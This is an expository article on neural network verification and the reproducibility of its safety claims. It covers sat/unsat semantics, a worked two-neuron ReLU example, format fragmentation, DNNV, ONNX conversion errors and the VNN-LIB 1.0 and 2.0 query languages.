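# Shared benchmarks and reusable artifacts in neural network verification, and the reproducibility of safety claims

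## What a verified safety claim states and what repeating it requires

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove, rather than test, how a trained neural network behaves. A test covers only the inputs it is run on. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network for every input in a given range, or else to find an input that breaks it. Early work in the field dealt with networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems. The oldest set of test problems, ACAS Xu, concerns aircraft collision avoidance. The network receives five measurements of an intruding aircraft, such as its distance and angle, and returns one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the nine properties that the system's engineers wrote for it. The network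 must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

A proof of such a property is a much stronger claim than a good test score, but it is harder for an outsider to judge. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers are complex programs that may contain bugs, and that they usually calculate with rounded numbers, which can introduce further errors. A second team that doubts a proof, or hopes to build on it, needs the same network, the same property and enough information to recreate the original run. Whether the team can get these depends on mundane details such as file formats and version numbers.

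### The verification problem

Mathematically, a trained network is a function f that turns a list of numbers x into another list of numbers f(x). A verification claim names a set P of inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs, and has the form:

*for all x in P, f(x) lies in Q.*

The claim covers only inputs in P. In many properties, P is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The most common property in the field's test problems is local robustness, where P contains every input close to one example and Q contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. If the example is an image, P might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

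Verifiers search for a violation of the property, which is an x in P for which f(x) lies outside Q. The query describes that violation. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its conditions true at once, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. Verifiers shorten these answers to "sat" and "unsat". Unsat therefore means that the property holds, while sat means that it fails, in which case the verifier also returns the violating input, called the counterexample. If a verifier stops without a decision or runs out of time, its answer is "unknown", which is evidence neither for the property nor against it.

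The reversal causes mistakes because the person writing the query usually has to negate the property by hand. To prove that an output never exceeds 1, they must ask for an input that pushes it above 1. A query for outputs of at most 1 would return sat for almost any network, whether or not the output can exceed 1.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU neuron is active when its input is zero or more and inactive when its input is negative. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two such neurons:

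h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The claim is that y never exceeds 1, which is true because y is the distance between x1 and x2. A verifier starts instead from the neurons, the limits on the inputs and the query "y > 1".

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, propagates ranges of values through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2. Adding the two intervals gives a y between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1, so the method cannot rule out a violation, but it has not found one either, so the answer is unknown. The bound is too loose because the method adds the maximums of h1 and h2 even though they occur at different inputs. Neuron h1 reaches 1 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and h2 only at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

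Most modern verifiers deal with this by branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole query. If the bounds rule out a violation, the answer is unsat. If the verifier finds a concrete violating input, the answer is sat and the search ends. Otherwise it picks a ReLU neuron whose phase is not yet fixed, splits the query into one branch where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and repeats the process on each branch. The property holds if every branch is unsat.

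In the example a single split, on the sign of x1 − x2, is enough:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 − x2. The input of the second neuron is zero or negative, so h2 = 0. Hence y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1.
- If x1 − x2 < 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. Hence y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

Neither branch allows a y above 1, so the query is unsat. The split works only if the verifier also applies the condition on x1 − x2 to the second neuron. A program that recomputed plain intervals from the inputs would still get an upper bound of 2 on y in the first branch. Isac and colleagues describe verifiers that avoid this by passing all the linear conditions of a branch to a linear programming solver, which decides whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

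A better bound would make even the split unnecessary. For any t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the function's two end points. Applying the line to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The unknown terms cancel and the proof is complete. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, is based on linear bounds of this general kind. For the same true claim, one program can therefore return unknown, another unsat after a split, and a third unsat immediately.

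If the claim is instead "y is at most 0.9", the query becomes "y > 0.9", and the intervals are again inconclusive. But the input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1, so the answer is sat and (1, 0) is the counterexample. Many verifiers run a quick search for such inputs before starting the slower analysis.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. The interval method above is sound because its bounds always enclose the values the network can produce. It is incomplete because loose bounds may fail to prove a true property and leave the verifier at "don't know", as the appendix to *FAME* (2026) explains and the example illustrates. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that returned "unknown" to every query would also be sound.

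Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because the number of phase combinations is finite. Once the search has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, the network is a linear function on that branch. However, 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good bounds cut off most of the tree in practice, but no known method does so for every network. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody has a generally fast algorithm for problems in that class. *E-Globe* (2026) gives this as the reason complete verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Completeness guarantees an answer only with unlimited time, so a complete verifier with a ten-minute limit will still leave some queries open.

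Both terms apply primarily to a method's theoretical design. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) stress in *SoundnessBench* that a verifier with a sound design may be unsound as software, because errors in the code can invalidate the theoretical guarantee.

### Why unsat is harder to check than sat

Anyone can check the sat answer for "y is at most 0.9". It comes with the input (1, 0), and one pass through the network gives y = 1. They don't need the verifier or any knowledge of how it found the input. The same check works for a large network using a computer, except when the output is so close to the limit that rounding decides the result.

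The unsat answer for "y is at most 1" comes with no such input, because it is a statement about all inputs. Testing them all would take too long even with only two inputs to the network. There are about 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, so there are more than 10^18 pairs, and a machine that tested a billion pairs per second would need about 36 years. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and image classifiers have hundreds or thousands.

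The difference has to do with the class NP, which consists of problems where every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. A counterexample is such evidence. Computer scientists know of no equally short evidence for every "no". A verifier can instead supply a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. For the example, the certificate would be tiny, containing only the split, one inequality for each branch, and the fact that the two branches together cover all inputs. For real networks, it can grow as large as the search tree.

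Without a certificate, a false unsat is hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues observe that a counterexample exposes the error at once, but that when nobody can find one, the wrong answer looks like a correct proof of a difficult property. When tools disagree in the field's annual competition, only the tool that reports a violation has to support its answer, by producing the input that causes the violation.

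### What a claim has to fix

A second team can now get most of the information it needs from three shared resources. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the common file format for trained networks. Its *Open Neural Network Exchange* page describes an open format with a common set of operators, the building blocks of a network, that lets developers use one model with many frameworks and tools. VNN-LIB is the common language for queries about networks in ONNX files. Daggitt announced its version 2.0 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025). VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. It defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

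In VNN-LIB 2.0 the query for the example looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

X[0] and X[1] stand for x1 and x2, and the last line describes the violation. The network's weights are in a separate ONNX file, which the user passes to the verifier together with the query. Stating the claim requires both files, and even together they leave several things unspecified.

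| What to fix | In the example | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Network file | Two neurons, each with weight 1 in the sum y | With a weight of 1.1 on h1, y reaches 1.1 at (1, 0) and the claim is false |
| Exact property | Inputs from 0 to 1, violation at y > 1 | With y ≥ 1 as the violation, (1, 0) satisfies the query and unsat becomes sat |
| Verifier version and settings | Intervals or linear bounds, with or without splitting | Intervals alone give "unknown" |
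| Arithmetic | Real numbers or 32-bit numbers | The limit 0.9 turns into about 0.89999998 |
| Hardware | Processor, memory, graphics card | A slower machine may run out of time; another processor may round differently |
| Time limit | Seconds allowed for the query | A shorter limit can turn unsat into "unknown" |

The second row matters because the two queries differ by a single character. "y never exceeds 1" is true, but "y always stays below 1" is false, and a reader cannot tell from "we verified an output bound of 1" which claim the verifier proved.

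Arithmetic is the easiest item to overlook. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed program calculates with rounded ones. This makes no difference to the claim that y never exceeds 1, because 1 is itself a 32-bit number and rounding never moves a smaller value above it. There is no such guarantee for larger networks. In floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), so the output can depend on the order in which a particular library adds numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX files do not contain enough implementation detail to settle such questions. Sharing a network file therefore fixes the weights but not every calculation that someone will perform with them.

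The competition illustrates how much detail a repeatable run takes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers ran all tools on a few named types of rented Amazon machines, with a time limit for each instance. The tools' developers supplied the settings and installation scripts. The entry for one verifier, ACT, gives the exact commit, which identifies one saved state of its code. To check counterexamples, the organizers ran each submitted input in one reference environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) on a CPU rather than a graphics card. Research papers often give less detail. Roy and colleagues remark that authors sometimes omit even the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB they used.

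### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

People use "reproducible" loosely, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has tried to pin the vocabulary down for the badges that it awards to papers. Its course for reviewers, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for a study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts or data. It then distinguishes three terms:

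- Repeatability: a researcher can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can obtain the same result with the authors' own artifacts.
- Replicability: an independent group can obtain the same result with artifacts that it develops completely independently.

These are the definitions of version 1.1, which ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, also bases its badges on. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the society swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match usage in other sciences, but did not change documents that already had badges. A "replicated" badge on a paper from 2019 therefore means what "reproduced" means today.

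For the two-neuron network, repeatability means that the team that proved the claim reruns its verifier on the same files and machine and gets unsat again. This can fail, for instance if the first run finished just inside the time limit and the second times out. Reproduction means that another group downloads the network file, the query and the stated version of the verifier, runs the verifier, and also gets unsat. That guards against a misreported result, but the second group inherits every error in the material. If the first team had typed "y > 10" instead of "y > 1", or if a bug made the verifier skip a branch, the reproduction would still succeed.

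Replication means that the other group builds the network from the three equations, writes its own query and uses its own verifier, or proves the claim with pencil and paper. An error in the original files would then go unnoticed only if the other group made the same error independently. A real trained network, however, may have millions of weights, and nobody can rebuild it from a description. The ACM definitions do not address this difficulty. Training a new network from the same recipe normally yields different weights, to which the original proof does not apply. Because the claim is about the network file itself, the nearest practical equivalent of replication is to keep that file and replace everything else.

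The definitions also assume that agreement between results is a matter of degree. Under the older text of the policy, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a second result has to match the first only within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. A tolerance is reasonable for running times, which vary between machines, but not for verdicts, because a property either holds or it does not. Two verdicts can still differ without contradicting each other. If the second run ends in "unknown", it fails to confirm the claim, but only a valid counterexample would refute it.

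A common practice, used in VNN-COMP, is to run different verifiers on the same network and query. This falls somewhere between reproduction and replication. It is a good way to catch a bug in one of the verifiers, but it cannot catch a mistake in the query, because all the verifiers share it.

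## How tool-specific formats led to duplicated specifications

Early verifiers did not share an input format. Each team built its program around its own, so anyone who wanted to check the same property with a second verifier had to rewrite it for that verifier.

Tool-specific formats remained in use after 2020. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, found that every solver still defined its own input format, although Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, date the problem to before 2020 and credit VNN-LIB with ending it. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, give the most detailed account. They catalogued the inputs of 13 verifiers to build a program that translates between them.

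### Thirteen verifiers and their files

| Verifier | Network format | Property format |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Reluplex-NNET | Fixed in the verifier's source code |
| Neurify | Neurify-NNET | Fixed in the verifier's source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | Part of ONNX, or two formats of their own | Python code for ERAN, their common framework |
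| Marabou | Reluplex-NNET or part of ONNX | Python code for Marabou |
| nnenum | Part of ONNX | Python code for nnenum |
| VeriNet | Part of ONNX, or Neurify-NNET | Python code for VeriNet |

Seven of the 13 tools could read ONNX files, which describe a network as a graph of operators, but each tool accepted a different set of operators. ERAN handled 22 operators, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. A network that loaded in one tool could therefore fail in another, even though both supported ONNX.

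The problem was worse for properties than for networks. Reluplex and Neurify had the property's inequalities written into their source code. To check a new property with Neurify, a user had to write code and recompile the program. Reluplex had a custom version for each ACAS Xu property. An outsider who wanted to know exactly what had been proved had to read the program, and could not easily tell a mistake in the property from a bug in the verifier.

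ACAS Xu became popular, so other teams translated it into different formats. One version converted the networks and properties to RLV for BaB and BaBSB. Another converted the networks to ONNX and hard-coded the properties for RefineZono. Translating a set of 500 properties about collisions between simulated vehicles for Reluplex required changing the network itself. The network contains a max-pooling layer, which outputs the largest of several numbers, and Reluplex did not support such layers. The translated version replaces the max-pooling layer with ordinary layers and ReLU neurons, using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The two networks compute the same function mathematically, but their files and neurons differ.

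Other benchmarks were never used beyond the verifier they were written for. The published Neurify benchmark contained 200 properties of DAVE, a driving network with 10,276 neurons. Some concerned changes in brightness and contrast, which were unusual at the time. Shriver and colleagues thought highly of the benchmark but reported that, because of its format, it had not been used with any other verifier. They could not find a published version of two MIPVerify benchmarks in the original format.

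### How a property changes when someone rewrites it

A small translation error can change the result, as the two-neuron network from the previous section shows. The query for the claim that y never exceeds 1 is "y greater than 1", which is unsat. If a translator writes "y at least 1" instead, the result is sat, and the second verifier finds a valid counterexample to a different claim, that y is always less than 1.

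The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the requirement is that y always stays below 1, but the network's maximum y is exactly 1. The correct query is "y at least 1". A translator who writes "y greater than 1" gets unsat and reports a proof of a requirement that the network violates.

Such slips are easy to make because some tools accept only one kind of inequality. Linear programming solvers, which many verifiers use internally, accept "at most" and "at least" constraints but not strict inequalities. The problem persisted in VNN-COMP 2026, where Shriver entered a new verifier, Agate. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate used its own query parser, which did not yet support strict inequalities.

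Translating a formula into words, or back, can also introduce errors. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its format with an adaptive cruise control network that outputs a suggested acceleration for the car. The formula requires the acceleration to lie between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3. An acceleration of 2 violates the first version and satisfies the second, so a team that worked from the sentence would verify a different property from a team that worked from the formula.

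Scaling causes errors that are harder to see. Image networks often receive rescaled pixels instead of the original ones. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, a network for pictures of clothing receives each pixel value minus 0.2860, divided by 0.3530. If the property allows each original pixel to change by 0.05, the limit for the rescaled pixel is 0.05/0.3530, or about 0.14. A translator who leaves the number at 0.05 makes each pixel's range about a third as wide as it should be. The verifier may well correctly answer unsat for a much weaker property than the intended one, and nothing in the run would look wrong.

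### DNNV: translating once instead of thirteen times

Shriver and colleagues addressed this duplication with DNNV, which lets users write each problem once. The user supplies an ONNX network, a property in a Python-based language called DNNP, and the name of a verifier. DNNV simplifies the network, reduces the property to a form that the verifier supports, writes both in the verifier's format, and runs the verifier. If the verifier returns sat, DNNV also passes the counterexample through the network to confirm the violation.

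Simplification replaces operators that few verifiers support with more common ones. Batch normalization is a typical case. It shifts and rescales the numbers that leave a layer, using constants that no longer change after training. If the layer computes z = Wx + b and the normalization computes γ(z − μ)/σ + β, substitution gives a single layer with

W′ = γW/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

A verifier that does not support batch normalization can process this layer. DNNV contains six other rules, most of them simpler, such as deleting operators that do nothing or merging a multiplication with the addition that follows it. Shriver and colleagues require the simplified network to give the same output as the original for every input. The outputs are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer may round the merged layer differently.

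Property reduction is more ambitious. DNNV negates the property, splits the result into separate cases and builds a new problem for each case, with two small layers added to the end of the network. For the claim that y never exceeds 1 there is only one case, y > 1. DNNV first removes the strict inequality by moving the limit to the next number that the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic the condition becomes y ≥ 1.00000012. The added layers then compute two outputs:

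s₀ = ReLU(1.00000012 − y)
s₁ = 0

s₀ is positive while y stays below the new limit, but falls to zero and no longer exceeds s₁ if y reaches it. The verifier therefore only has to prove that s₀ is always greater than s₁. This has the same form as a claim that a classifier always scores the first of two classes higher, so a tool that can check only that kind of claim can now check this one.

The proof that this reduction is correct assumes that there is a largest representable number below any given limit. Shriver and colleagues point out that this holds for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers. Many verifiers reason about real numbers. If a network's true maximum were 1.00000005, the network would violate the original property, but the rewritten query would be unsat. The gap is tiny and would rarely matter in practice, but it means that even a translation with a published proof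 preserves the property only under a stated condition.

To measure the benefit of DNNV, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks that the 13 verifiers had used. They excluded pairs in which the verifier could not handle an activation function in the benchmark's networks, which left 223 pairs. DNNV increased the number of pairs that worked from 68 (30%) to 166 (74%). Planet went from 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

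These figures show whether a verifier can run on a benchmark, not whether it can solve any of the problems in it. They are still good evidence that formats were a major obstacle, because the verification algorithms were the same in both counts. A drawback of DNNV is that every result also depends on its 8,400 lines of Python, and an error in a shared step, such as a simplification rule, could cause many verifiers to give wrong results in the same way. The check on counterexamples guards only sat answers against such errors.

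### VNN-LIB 1.0

DNNV left the tools' formats as they were and translated between them. The VNN-LIB project instead asked the tools to read one format. VNN-COMP has used it since the competition's second edition, in 2021. Demarchi and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a combination of two existing languages. The network is an ONNX file that uses only a selected set of 21 operators. The property is a list of statements in SMT-LIB, a language that researchers had long used to give logical problems to automated solvers. For the two-neuron example, the statements are:

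```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

Names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs, and names that begin with Y stand for its outputs. The network is in a separate ONNX file, as in version 2.0.

Roy and colleagues, who developed the successor format, list four defects of version 1.0. The first is that it had no formal syntax, or exact rules for which files are valid. Solvers ended up with incompatible variants of the format. Ladner and colleagues explain that there was no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and each parser accepted slightly different files.

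The 1.0 paper shows how this could happen. It allows an element in a table of inputs to be named either by its row and column or by its position in a single sequence. For the sequence, Demarchi and colleagues prescribe row-major order, which counts along each row in turn, but their formula counts down the columns. In a table with two rows and three columns, the second element of the first row is X_1 according to the text and X_2 according to the formula. Two programmers who both followed the paper could therefore put a limit on different inputs.

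Researchers disagree about what version 1.0 could express, a question that an exact grammar would have settled. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express properties with linear arithmetic, such as a sum of two variables, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

The second defect is limited expressive power. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, but many useful properties compare two runs. For example, an engineer may want to show that a larger input always gives a larger output, or that a compressed network behaves like the original. The usual workaround was to merge several networks, or several copies of one, into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver can then no longer reuse information about one copy when analyzing another, and that the file being verified is not one of the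 files that will run in practice.

The third defect is the lack of types. An author could not specify whether a number was a real number or a 32-bit one, so two solvers could interpret the same file differently and solve different problems. The fourth is the lack of a semantics, a rule that assigns to each query the exact mathematical problem it represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver answers the query correctly, or that a program which generates queries has preserved the user's property. Roy and colleagues add that the lack of a semantics hinders work on proof certificates.

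ONNX has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the central operation of most image networks, in a single sentence, which says that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For other details, the documentation refers readers to software libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. If two verifiers handle an unusual operator setting differently, the standard may not specify which is correct.

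Cordeiro and colleagues also criticize the length of the queries. Their example is a robustness property for images with 792 input values and ten classes. It takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB, because each input needs its own lower and upper limit, which already makes 1,584 inequalities. No reviewer will read them all, so in practice people trust the script that generated the file, and that script may not be part of the benchmark.

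A related complaint is that version 1.0 has no link to datasets. A robustness benchmark usually covers many images from a known collection, but the query records only the resulting limits, not which image they came from, how much change the author allowed, or how the pixels were rescaled. Someone who suspects the scaling error described above would have to reconstruct all of this from the numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a whole dataset into the specification, since training sets can contain millions of items. They favour higher-level languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle, which load the data by name.

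### Networks altered to fit the format

When a property did not fit into VNN-LIB, benchmark authors could change the network instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes their descriptions of several such cases.

LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The goal was to prove that the network always stays close to simple linear formulas that approximate it. The permitted output therefore depends on the input, and this could not be written in VNN-LIB. The solution was to add a skip connection, which carries the input values past the other layers to the end of the network, and then a linear layer that combines these values with the output. The same method works on the two-neuron network. To prove that y never exceeds x1 + x2, one adds a layer that computes z = y −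 x1 − x2 and checks whether any input gives z > 0, so the query refers only to an output.

The second case, ml4acopf, concerns networks that predict how to operate an electric power grid. Verifiers check how badly a prediction can violate physical and operating limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. Some of these limits involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support. The benchmark therefore includes the formulas in the network, as a second component that takes the prediction and computes the size of each violation. The query only has to compare each size with a threshold.

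NN4Sys includes networks that help a database find records. The original design is a tree in which the first network's output determines which of several other networks handles the request. Because verifiers had poor or no support for this switching step, NN4Sys uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

In each case the verified file differs from the deployed one, but the consequences vary. The larger LinearizeNN file still contains the original controller unchanged, so a proof carries over to the controller as long as the added layers are correct. The same is true of the prediction network in ml4acopf, but there most of the property has moved into the network file, leaving a threshold and none of the physics in the query. If one of the formulas contained a wrong sign, every verifier would accept it as part of the network. In NN4Sys, the single network is a different function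 with different weights from the tree it replaced, so a proof about the network is no evidence about the tree.

Some workarounds had causes other than the format. One benchmark with vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, uses smaller networks and replaces one kind of normalization with another because the originals were too hard to verify, so a better query language would not have helped. The newer query language, VNN-LIB 2.0, has also not yet removed the older workarounds. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe LinearizeNN, ml4acopf and NN4Sys in much the same terms as before, although all three now also come with VNN-LIB 2.0 queries.

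### Errors in conversion to ONNX

Even a benchmark author who intends no changes usually has to convert the network. Most people train networks in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and then export them to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem using f for the trained network and f* for the exported one. The verifier proves a property of f*, and whether f also has that property depends on the converter.

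Converting a network to ONNX changes its operations as well as its file type. The converter records the network as a graph, replaces each operation with ONNX operators, optimizes the graph and writes it to a file. An operation does not always map to a single operator; PyTorch's operation for the largest value in each row, for instance, becomes a combination of two.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) classified the symptoms and causes of 200 resolved problem reports, 100 each from the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. About 75% of the defects were in the step that replaces operations. Many failures were crashes, which are easy to notice, but in 33% of the reports the converter produced a network that behaved incorrectly. In one PyTorch case, the converted network made a different prediction from the original.

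The 33% is a share of reported failures, not of all conversions, and people may be more likely to report some kinds of failure than others. In a separate experiment cited by Jajal and colleagues, Louloudakis and colleagues converted networks from one framework to another and found failures in 10 of 36 conversions. This is closer to a failure rate, but the sample is small and the conversions did not simply end at an ONNX file, so the figure does not apply directly to verification benchmarks. It does show that conversions need to be checked for faithfulness.

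Silent conversion errors matter most for verification. A wrongly converted network is still a valid ONNX file, so all verifiers would load it and might agree on the result, and a counterexample check that used the same file would not detect the error. One safeguard is to run the original and converted networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This catches gross errors, but it covers only a limited number of inputs, and verification is supposed to provide stronger evidence than such tests.

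The problem disappears if the finished product runs the ONNX file itself. A conversion error may then make the network less accurate, but the proof still concerns the right file. Daggitt and colleagues argue for this arrangement, with one ONNX file as the only authoritative version of the network. It is plausible in practice, since 37 of 54 respondents in a survey by Jajal and colleagues used conversion tools to deploy their networks. Roy and colleagues argue for keeping the network outside the query for the same reason, so that verifiers can work directly on the file that will run. Merging or altering the network removes this advantage.

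### The case for a simple format

VNN-LIB 1.0 succeeded despite its many defects, in large part because it was simple. A query is a list of inequalities in brackets, which Ladner and colleagues acknowledge made parsing easy for every tool. Roy and colleagues call the format widely adopted. In 2021, nnenum could run on one of the 19 benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues had collected. By 2025, VNN-COMP offered 25 benchmarks in a common format, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them. Better tools account for some of that progress, but without the format each team would have needed its own translation of every benchmark.

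Demarchi and colleagues also chose to restrict the list of ONNX operators to those whose meaning was understood well enough to avoid uncertainty in the verification. The restriction excluded residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. They planned to add both later.

The long lists of numbers in a VNN-LIB 1.0 query are tedious to read, but they help reproducibility because they contain every limit, and those limits stay the same over time. A DNNP property can be short because it is a Python program. Shriver and colleagues' clothing example imports two software packages, downloads the image collection and computes the limits when it runs. If a package changes or the download disappears, the property may stop working or produce different limits.

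Tool developers still rely on version 1.0 of the format. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both 1.0 and 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools fell back to 1.0 whenever they did not recognize a construct in 2.0. One entrant, SobolBox, accepted only 1.0.

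## A common query language with a defined meaning: VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0 replaces the loosely described format of 2021 with a language in which every valid query is intended to have exactly one meaning. Daggitt asked the field's mailing list, vnn-list, for comments on a draft in July 2025 and released the standard that December. Roy and colleagues then published the theory behind it: a grammar, a type system and a semantics. They also wrote all three in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. Such a check can show that the language's definition is consistent, but not that any particular verifier follows it.

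### Why SMT-LIB was not enough

SMT-LIB, from which version 1.0 had borrowed its notation, already has a precise grammar and semantics, so the obvious remedy would have been to adopt those too. But an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, including whatever plays the part of the network. Written that way, the two-neuron example looks like this:

```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
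(define-fun relu ((t Real)) Real
  (ite (> t 0.0) t 0.0))
(assert (and (>= x1 0.0) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= x2 0.0) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (> (+ (relu (- x1 x2)) (relu (- x2 x1))) 1.0))
(check-sat)
```

The third command defines ReLU ("ite" stands for if-then-else), and the last assertion contains the entire network. Anyone who knows SMT-LIB can work out the meaning from this file alone.

Translating a large network into SMT-LIB is possible but awkward. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that SMT-LIB has no built-in type for tensors, the tables of numbers that networks process, so a translator has to express them in other terms. The translation is also a different file from the one that runs in the product, which is why VNN-LIB keeps the network in a separate ONNX file.

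As a result, half of each problem is in a file whose meaning VNN-LIB does not control. ONNX describes its operators informally and keeps changing them. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 operator sets, or numbered releases of the operator list, with 149 additions and 217 updates in total. An update can change a network's output. For example, up to operator set 12, a Softmax node with default settings turned the values of an image into proportions that added up to 1 across the whole image. Since set 13, the proportions have added up to 1 within each row. If VNN-LIB had copied the ONNX definitions into its own text, it would have needed a new version for every ONNX release.

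### The network theory

Roy and colleagues instead wrote down the minimum that VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. They call this list a network theory and write it as Ψ. It works like a form with blanks, which someone has to fill in for a particular format:

- the number types, such as float32 or int32, and the set of values that each stands for
- the tensors, and a rule for deciding whether a tensor has a given type and shape
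- the networks, with the types and shapes of their inputs and outputs
- a way to refer to the output of any node inside a network
- a rule for deciding whether two networks have the same structure
- for each network and node output, the mathematical function that computes its value
- the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic for each number type

The rest of the language definition uses only these items. Defining them for one version of ONNX gives a complete query language, and if a later version adds a number type, only those definitions have to change. The theory could also describe PyTorch's own file format, although the standard assumes ONNX.

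The most important thing VNN-LIB leaves undefined is the function the network computes. For the two-neuron network, that function is easy to define as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with each operation rounded to 32 bits. Nobody has yet written such a definition for ONNX as a whole, so a VNN-LIB query has an exact meaning only if the network's function is defined separately.

In practice, each network theory corresponds to one ONNX operator set. The verifier can read the set's number from the network file, so the query does not specify it. If a user supplies several networks with different operator sets, the verifier should currently stop with an error, though the developers are discussing how to relax this rule.

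### The two-input example, line by line

A 2.0 file opens with a line that gives the language version, so that tools can detect a file they are not compatible with. Next come the declarations of networks, and after them the assertions. For the example, using 32-bit numbers, they are:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
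(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The first line declares a network named "toy". The second declares its input, X, as a list of two 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the third declares its output, Y, as a list of one. The fourth and fifth lines limit x1 and x2 to the range from 0 to 1. Positions count from zero, so X[0] is x1, and each operator comes before the values it applies to. The last line describes the violation, an output above 1.

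In VNN-LIB 2.0, unlike in version 1.0, query writers choose the variable names and refer to a table element by all its coordinates, as in X[0,2] for row 0 and column 2. This removes the confusion between rows and columns that the 1.0 paper could cause.

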